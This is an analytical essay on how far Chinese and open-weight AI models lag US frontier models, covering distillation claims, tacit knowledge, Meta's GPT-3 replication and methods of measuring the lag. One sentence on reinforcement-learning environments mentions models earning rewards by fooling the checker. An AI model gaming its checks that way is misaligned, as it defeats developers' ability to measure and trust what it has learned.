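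### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert also thinks distillation is not a crucial factor, and he expects any effect on how far Chinese models lag to be hard to measure.

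CNAS argues that MiniMax and the others are skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market, so it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to invest so heavily in something that didn't benefit them. But the investment was small, which weakens this inference. If a campaign costs a few million dollars, it makes sense for a company to run one even for a modest improvement. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* similarly argues that Moonshot would probably distil Claude even if doing so helped only a little.

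CNAS also cites Chinese researchers who describe distillation as a shortcut the industry relies on, and notes that China has few equivalents of Scale AI, an American company that supplies expert-written training data. Chinese developers may depend on Claude because they can't easily buy such data at home. But they may equally have had little reason to build that industry while Claude's answers were cheaper. In that case, losing access to American models would raise their costs for a while but not stop their progress, because they could pay experts or train on the outputs of one another's open-weight models.

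The history of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't establish how much distillation helped. On Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, the best American model led the best Chinese one by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025, by SCSP's reading of the chart. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. Most of the narrowing happened more than a year before Anthropic's accusations, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning to build R1. SCSP says that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from the gains of distillation. Chinese labs have also developed techniques that they could not have learned from an American model's answers. Chan mentions DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a more efficient way for a model to process long texts that Z.ai adopted, and a Moonshot design that handles up to a million tokens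 much more efficiently.

Analysts have also looked for signs that one model was trained on another's outputs, for example by comparing the words and phrases that each overuses. By this measure, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

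In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot AI had used large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to train Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that the claim lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, called K3's results "impossible to explain through distillation alone" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*).

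The timing supports Bakker. Fable 5 was still new in June, when US restrictions led Anthropic to disable it worldwide, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. General training for a model of K3's size takes months, so Moonshot must have done most of it before anyone outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 widely. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of K3's training, and older Claude models could have contributed earlier. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* similarly concludes that distillation clearly contributed but was nowhere near the whole explanation. It adds that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index is exactly on the Chinese trend line. So Fable 5 doesn't seem to have given Moonshot an unusual boost, though the trend may itself include years of distillation from other models.

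A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this with results from a private security test. In each of the test's ten scenarios, a model must find and exploit real software flaws, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6, as did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The flaws were not public, so the Chinese companies can't have trained on the answers.

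A student could outperform its teacher in several ways. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student learns from better work than the teacher's average. It can also learn from several teachers, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

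Lebovic's result has other possible explanations. GLM 5.1 may have learned less from Claude's outputs than its accusers think, and a model with stricter safeguards might refuse some hacking tasks that it could have done. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also beat GLM 5.1, so it had overtaken an older Claude model but not the frontier models.

Some people would worry about distillation even if it weren't the main cause of China's progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how far China would catch up if American companies slowed down. They distinguish between Chinese capabilities that come from domestic compute, talent and data and those that come from the United States through channels including distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and it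 may be easier to stop than the other channels.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage has complained that this debate lacks quantitative analysis. A direct test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the frontier, and outsiders have neither the developers' data nor their base models. Smaller controlled experiments are affordable, and CNAS recommends more of them. Those published in May 2026 trained student models of at most 4 billion parameters, and their reported results cover imitation of a teacher model but not the large-scale reinforcement learning that a leading Chinese model goes through afterwards.

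## What can a follower not learn from outside?

A follower can copy papers, downloaded weights and the answers of a rival's model onto its own computers, but leaders also know a good deal that doesn't spread this way. Some of it is secret, meaning that the company could publish it but chooses not to. The rest is tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people can't fully put into words and mostly learn by working together. A leak can reveal a secret, but a follower could have every document and still lack the tacit knowledge.

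Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and pass it on impersonally, in documents or "computer files". Program code and model weights are explicit by this definition, so AI should be unusually easy to copy for anyone who gets the files. The best-documented cases of tacit knowledge come from technologies that people had to build by hand.

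### A laser that nobody built from papers

The TEA laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. Collins describes the laser as fairly simple in *The TEA Set* (1974). The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the basic version could build another in a few days.

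Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and many articles were available by then. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges.

Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the builders didn't know which features mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought was insignificant. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. One group found them impossible to make. A second British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six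 months and £2,000.

The study doesn't clearly separate tacit knowledge from secrecy, because some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins doesn't claim that written sources could never be enough. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser. Collins takes this as a sign that a laboratory could reinvent the device without the literature.

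### Copies of the first atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because two countries tried to copy a design they knew had worked. The dates below come from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which includes a study written with Spinardi.

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | What it had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
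| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | A manual that British scientists from the American project wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Limited Soviet help, including shredded documents |

Both copies took longer than the original. The Soviet team had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments, and struggled to cast large blocks of explosive without flaws. The British veterans could list the bomb's components, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The British also could not stop their explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in the moulds, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape.

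These dates overstate how hard the bomb was to copy. Each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, a huge industrial task that may have determined how long its project took, and Britain gave its project fewer resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that they can't tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Knowing what had worked helped the Soviet team concentrate on one material and one design, whereas the Americans had pursued several.

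Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites the American laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952. Its first two tests failed even though it had access to the documents of Los Alamos, where American scientists had designed the first bombs. But Livermore was deliberately trying new materials, so the failures show the difficulty of original work at least as much as the difficulty of copying.

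However, in a later Livermore experiment, three young physicists with no weapons experience designed an atomic bomb using only unclassified information, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They did not have to build it, though, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with construction. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

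### What is different about software

One British group told Collins that it had built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy never worked and the group gave up. Copies of software rarely fail this way. A developer that downloads Kimi K2.5 gets exactly the parameters that Moonshot published and can run them without knowing how Moonshot produced them. Tacit knowledge starts to matter when the developer wants to train a successor.

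Practice is also easier in software. A weapons designer could test a bomb only occasionally, while an AI developer can train hundreds of small models and learn from each. A follower in AI can therefore rebuild know-how far more quickly than the Soviet or British engineers could.

But small tests can't answer every question. By the late 1980s American weapons designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, and still had to adjust them to match real explosions. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy was within 25% of it. AI developers have a similar difficulty when they scale up. A talk at the engineering conference @Scale about Meta's copy of GPT-3 covered the limits of applying results from small experiments to large runs.

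Tacit knowledge can also turn into something people buy. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories can buy a machine. Nvidia's Megatron-LM has done something similar for splitting a model across many chips.

### Why followers need research of their own

Even when a method is fully public, a company needs people who can recognise that it matters and make it work. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to see the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one of the psychology experiments they cite, students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

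In Cohen and Levinthal's theory, R&D produces new knowledge and also lets a firm use other people's. Economists normally expect spillovers to discourage research, since rivals share the benefits. Cohen and Levinthal predicted that spillovers would also encourage it, because they give a firm more to gain from being able to understand its rivals' research. They expected this encouragement to be stronger where the knowledge is hard to learn.

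They tested the theory on 1,719 business units of 318 American companies, combining data on R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 with the survey of research managers by Levin and colleagues. According to AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity*, the results broadly supported the theory and included a positive relationship between spillovers and R&D. The test was indirect because it measured how much companies spent on research, not whether those that spent more copied their rivals faster.

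The idea should apply to software at least as well as to manufacturing, since it concerns what people understand rather than what they can build. It suggests another reason why MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on experiments than on final training runs. They may need some of those experiments to understand other companies' results. If so, a developer that cuts its experiments to save compute could become worse at copying. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer judge new developments in it, so it never sees a reason to return.

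### What went wrong when Meta copied GPT-3

Meta started its copy of GPT-3 with nearly all the explicit knowledge it could have wanted. Its researchers largely used the settings that OpenAI had published, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training, and followed Nvidia's public code in setting the initial values of the parameters (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Meta also published the unusually frank 114-page log that its engineers kept during the run.

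Most of the interruptions came from hardware. The chips in a large run exchange results constantly, so one broken machine can stop all the others. Meta's engineers restarted the run on 992 chips by hand at least 35 times in two months and replaced more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

Training also went wrong at several points, when the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, shot up instead of falling. The engineers found they could usually recover by going back to an earlier saved version and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of text shifts the parameters. They had to choose the restart point by watching other signs of whether training was stable. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. OpenAI's published settings didn't cover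 how to do any of this.

*OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model, estimates how much time the run lost to interruptions. At the speed Meta reported, the computation should have taken about 33 days, but the run lasted between 56 and 63 days, so it made useful progress only 52% to 59% of the time. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the reported speed was the fastest the run achieved.

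OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, roughly matched the original on 10 of 16 tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did worse on three. It fell further behind when the prompt did contain examples. Some of these differences may come from the testing. On one reading test, Meta couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published score even with OpenAI's own model, which suggests that the two companies ran the test differently.

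Meta's later runs show how quickly a company can learn this kind of engineering. Llama 3 405B trained on about 16,000 chips for 54 days and had 419 failures, roughly one every three hours, but software handled 99% of the recoveries, according to sam.onl (2026), the slides of a talk on large training runs. Engineers had to step in for the other 1%, compared with about a third of the restarts on OPT-175B. Llama 3 also had only about one failure for every 2,000 days of chip time, compared with one restart for every 500 or so on OPT-175B, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of failure and Llama 3 ran on newer chips.

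Much of this know-how is now written down. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists public logs from several large training runs between 2021 and 2023. Argonne National Laboratory's course slides, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), teach automatic restarts and recovery from failures to scientists who have never trained a language model at scale.

Inexperience can be expensive even so. The compute that a project has to pay for is proportional to

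total compute used / final run's compute ÷ utilisation

where utilisation is again the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the developer achieves. Suppose an experienced team uses twice as much compute in total as its final run needs, at 50% utilisation, and a new team uses five times as much, at 30%. The ratios are 4 and 16.7, so the new team pays for about four times as much chip time to train the same model. A follower with few chips can afford such inexperience least.

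EleutherAI's copy of GPT-3 was much smaller than the original, probably more because the group was short of chips than because it lacked know-how. The group got the copy working after relatively few experiments.

### What frontier developers still hide

Followers of today's best models have much less information to work from than Meta and EleutherAI had. The table gives a rough judgement of how a follower could obtain each thing that leaders hide.

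| What the leader hides | Can a follower infer it from the leader's model? | Can it buy it? | Must it rediscover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of training data | Barely | The data, but not the proportions | Yes, with many small runs |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Only which skills they train | Partly | Mostly |
| Failed experiments | No | Only by hiring people who know of them | Mostly |
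| Engineering of large clusters | No | Largely, as software, services and staff | The details of its own machines |
| Concealed reasoning | Partly, from answers and summaries | No | Yes, through reinforcement learning |
| Models never released | No | No | Entirely |

Even experts find it hard to work out what data a finished model was trained on. When Google's PaLM did better than other models of its generation, Zhang and colleagues could only speculate that better and more varied data was the reason. A follower can look for a good mixture by training small models on different collections. Meta's team did this with EleutherAI's text collection, The Pile, and removed parts that seemed to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model unstable.

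Reinforcement learning environments consist of the tasks a model practises on and the checkers that score its attempts. A follower that sees a rival's model repair software well can guess that the model practised on such repairs, but it can't see the tasks or the many fixes that stop a model from earning rewards by fooling the checker. Epoch AI expects followers to need their own environments even if they train on a rival's outputs. Followers can buy some environments from suppliers or pay experts to write tasks, so the obstacle is more money and engineering than secrecy.

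Failed experiments are the hardest to learn about from outside, though knowing about them would save a follower a lot of testing. In the earlier example, where one of 20 approaches works, a follower that already knows ten that don't tests 5.5 on average instead of 10.5. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says that experiments can take ten times as many resources as the final run, and that most companies leave them out when they report a model's carbon footprint.

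Companies rarely explain why they abandon models. Meta reportedly discussed dropping Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest open-weight model, in favour of a closed one, according to Epoch AI. If Behemoth's training had gone badly, rivals would learn why only from leaks or people who had worked on it.

Hiring is the most direct way to buy tacit knowledge, as it was for some of the laser builders. Meta hired many researchers for its Superintelligence Labs, but in April 2026 Epoch AI was still waiting to see the results. A few researchers can bring an understanding of what their old employer tried, but they can't bring its clusters, and each may have seen only part of the work. The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos faced both limits.

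A model that a leader keeps to itself gives a follower no answers to train on. If the leader also keeps quiet about it, followers don't know that the capability is possible. The TEA laser shows how much this knowledge can matter. Canadian researchers first operated it in early 1968, after other people had assured them that the principle could not work, and it stayed secret for two years. Most of the British scientists first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to.

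### Skilled followers and AI agents

The rapid copies of o1 and AlphaFold 2 are the best evidence against a large role for tacit knowledge. DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, without access to OpenAI's staff or its environments. It could not have done so if essential parts of the method could be learned only by working at OpenAI.

Both followers had extensive relevant experience, though. DeepSeek had already trained its own large models and developed GRPO before OpenAI previewed o1, and RoseTTAFold's developers specialised in proteins. The theory of absorptive capacity predicts that such followers will be fast and that a newcomer with the same public information will be slow. Successful copies are also easier to notice than failures, since developers seldom announce that they tried to reproduce a rival's model and gave up.

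The hydrogen bomb shows a similar pattern. The United States took seven years from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first nuclear weapon than for later steps. Leading Chinese AI developers are well past the equivalent first step, so acquiring tacit knowledge probably takes them months, whereas it might take a new entrant years.

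AI agents could lower the barrier for new entrants that lack experienced engineers by supplying some of the same know-how. An agent that has learned from public code, manuals and training logs can write the software to split a model across chips, or read an error message and suggest a fix.

Researchers can test whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results by giving it the paper without the code. Collins asked a similar question about lasers, whether anyone could build one from written sources alone. An agent that passed every such test would be a great help with published methods. Passing would be much weaker evidence that it could reproduce methods that leaders hide, because the test gives the agent a description of what to build. Agents can search for a hidden data mixture or training recipe by running experiments, but those experiments take compute, which followers lack.

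Epoch AI points out that companies with more compute can run more of the best models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. A leader can also use its strongest agents before it releases them, while followers can use only the agents they can rent, download or build.

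## Are followers catching up faster than they used to?

Papers, downloadable weights, distillation and hiring all help followers catch up, and several groups now measure how long that takes. Their figures for 2026 range from less than two months to about eight. Some of the spread reflects real differences between skills, but much of it comes from how each group measures the delay.

### How to compute a lag

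The usual way to measure the lag is to take the follower's score today and count the days since the leader first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched the index in October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime.

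A lag computed this way grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases a better model, so measuring it on a release day makes the follower look closer than it usually is. Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day in a period. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

Scores rarely match exactly, so the measured lag depends on how close two scores must be to count as level. When Epoch AI compares the United States and China, it treats models as level if their scores are within one point. On 1 December 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8, which is 1.5 points higher, so Epoch counts the lag from o3's release in April and gets seven and a half months. With a two-point margin, Qwen3-Max would have been level with o3, and the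 count would have started from the next American advance.

To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark scores many times and refits the index each time. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. By this rule, the average lag was four months for January to May 2026. It would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

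Another method is to fit a smooth trend line to each side's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The blogger scaling01 prefers this method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), but notes that it can hide a sudden break in the trend. In July 2026, the trend lines put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about 6.1 months behind on a preliminary ECI score, while comparing K3 with the American models just above and below it gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. On Artificial Analysis's main index, the same two methods gave 2.9 months and 1.2 to 1.6 months, so the choice of index changed the estimate more than the choice of method did.

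### What the main series show

Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and was as short as four months at other times.

Over nearly the same period, Epoch AI found an average lag of only three months for open-weight models. The best open-weight models of those years included some from Meta, an American company, so the two figures cover different groups of followers. Different rules for ties may also explain part of the difference.

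The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measured a longer lag. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, that model was about as capable in April 2026 as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

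It then finds the values of capability and difficulty that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

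Two other groups looked only at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, where it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One of those attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives less weight to the longer lag because the institute used only a few simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October on Epoch's own hacking index. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

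| Who measured | Follower | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | June 2026 | 4–7 months |
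| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking only | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Comparing rows from different groups can't show a trend, because their tests differ. Within each group's own figures, the evidence is mixed. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so its figure has fallen. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models has gone up slightly. Raschka's release-day lags were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with no steady direction. (Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out in December 2026.)

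Chinese developers have narrowed their lag considerably since May 2024, when it was 14 months, but most of that improvement had happened by early 2025. By December 2025, the lag on Epoch AI's index was back above seven months.

### Matching the first model of an era

The strongest claim that followers are speeding up comes from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic. For each era, they picked the closed and open models that experts generally considered best at the time and averaged their scores on benchmarks typical of the period. They conclude that in each new era, open models take half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

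The gap was wide at the start of the early scaling era, when GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 on tests of school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions, and Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap in July 2024 with a score of 86. In the reasoning era, R1 started only 12.1 points behind OpenAI's o1, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025. The agentic-era benchmarks cover long programming jobs, web research and other office work.

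| First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between leading closed releases | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | nearly 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| o1 | R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

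The first time listed in the table is measured from GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch in March 2023. The last column shows the time taken divided by the average time between releases.

With three eras, there are only two chances to see catch-up time halve, and the second depends on which model started the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues say most experts choose Claude Opus 4.5 because it worked so reliably. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and did better on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 6, or about 30%.

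Even a true halving wouldn't mean that open models are getting closer to the frontier. The first model of an era is a fixed target, often an early version of a new idea, and the leaders keep improving while followers work towards it. By the time the updated R1 matched o1, OpenAI had released o3, which was 5.1 points ahead of the updated R1 on the ECI. When Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Kimi was 6.1 points behind the best American model on the index, GPT-5.4 Pro. The one-point difference between these gaps is well within the error of the scores, but there is no sign that the open models had moved closer. The last column of the table suggests the same, although more frequent releases may each bring a smaller improvement.

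The time taken to match the first model is still useful for measuring how long a new kind of capability is available only in closed models. That matters to customers and to anyone who has to fix security flaws before attackers can download a capable model.

### What happened when the tests changed

Judging by their scores, Chinese models seemed to have almost caught up with American ones in mid-2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index, published in April, found that the gap between the two countries' best models had largely closed. Artificial Analysis's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came third on the company's Intelligence Index in July with 57 points, three points behind the leader.

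At the end of October the company revised the index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. This counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its weights weren't out yet. Models that people could already download did much worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both scored 32, below even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

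The gap then grew again. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro was in 12th place with 47, according to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. The gap had widened by 15 points, about nine from the change of tests and the other six from newer American models.

One explanation for the nine points is that Chinese developers tune their models to public benchmarks. A model trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that closely resemble a public test will do better on that test than on similar work elsewhere. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested a lag of about two months, while CAISI found eight. On SMT 2025, a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance,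 so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

Such a pattern could have causes other than tuning. Both models scored close to the maximum on the mathematics test, which leaves little room for a gap, and the private tests may be harder. American developers also publish flattering scores. SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that developers' own scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries.

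Kimi K3 also did very well on AA-Briefcase, a private test in which a model works through large collections of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1,543, second to Claude Fable 5 at 1,574. K3 could not have scored this well merely by learning the public benchmarks.

K3 was much weaker in other areas. In the same month, AISI and CAISI tested its hacking ability, including whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). As scaling01 points out, Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had no tests of hacking and hardly any of mathematics.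 Of the 35, 24 tested vision or work as an agent. A follower can be nearly level in the areas it concentrates on and far behind in others, so its average depends on which areas the index includes.

The 18-point gap on the revised index and Raschka's 93-day lag both come from Artificial Analysis scores, and they are compatible because American models improved a great deal in those 93 days. Converting points into months requires scores for older models on the same tests.

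### Release dates and unreleased models

All these lags run from one public release to another, but developers often finish a model long before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5, the public version. If a leader waits 114 days and a follower only 30, a 95-day lag between their releases means a 179-day lag between the finished models.

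Long delays are not new, so they probably can't explain why open models matched the first model of each era sooner. But they mean that most published lags understate how far ahead the leaders are inside their own companies. Raschka's figures have a smaller error in the other direction, because he counts from the day a model's weights become public. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3 in mid-July, with the weights due at the end of the month, so counting from the launch would make K3's lag up to two weeks shorter.

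The comparison omits some leading models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 but never put it on general sale. scaling01 estimates that it would have scored about 161 on the ECI, against 155.5 for Kimi K3 three months later.

However, including Mythos Preview would not have changed K3's lag. The usual method measures lag from when the leader passed the follower's current level, and American models had passed K3's level months before Mythos Preview appeared. For the same reason, if a leader doubled its advantage tomorrow, the lag would stay the same until the follower's next release.

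A forward-looking lag avoids this problem by measuring how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have reached it sooner. It matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index in November, and the older Fable 5 was close to Mythos Preview on the ECI. If Fable 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the lag was about seven months. The two indexes use different tests, though, so this is only a rough check on the forecast.

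### Months and capability

A constant lag can hide a growing difference in what the models can do. METR's time horizon makes this easy to see. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. According to scaling01, time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. The leader's advantage is then

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

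A leader four months ahead of a follower can always handle tasks twice as long. The table starts with a leader whose horizon is one hour.

| | Leader | Follower, four months behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| One year later | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Two years later | 64 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |

The lag and the ratio stay the same, but the difference grows from half an hour to most of a working week. Which measure matters depends on the use. If a valuable job takes 50 hours, the leader can do it at the end of the second year, but the follower needs up to four more months.

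The ratio also grows if progress speeds up. With a doubling time of two months, a leader with the same four-month lead could handle tasks four times as long as the follower could. Progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. According to 祁, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though that figure is uncertain and covers only one company.

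When the frontier advances faster, followers can also trail by fewer months and still be about as far behind in capability. The time open models took to match the first model of an era fell from nearly 17 months to 8.5 around the time progress first accelerated. At the new pace, the frontier advanced about as far in 8.5 months as it would have in 16 at the old pace.

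## Does a short Chinese lag show that compute is not the constraint?

Press reports often compare America's AI spending with its lead over China. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, although private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A reader could easily conclude that most of the American money had bought very little.

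Critics of the chip controls similarly argue that compute is not the constraint, because China lags only briefly despite its shortage. Their conclusion depends on how long the lag would be if compute did matter. Six months is surprisingly short if a shortage this large should delay a follower by three years, but not if it should delay one by nine months.

### How large the shortage is

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips that Chinese organisations can use, including those they rent abroad. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

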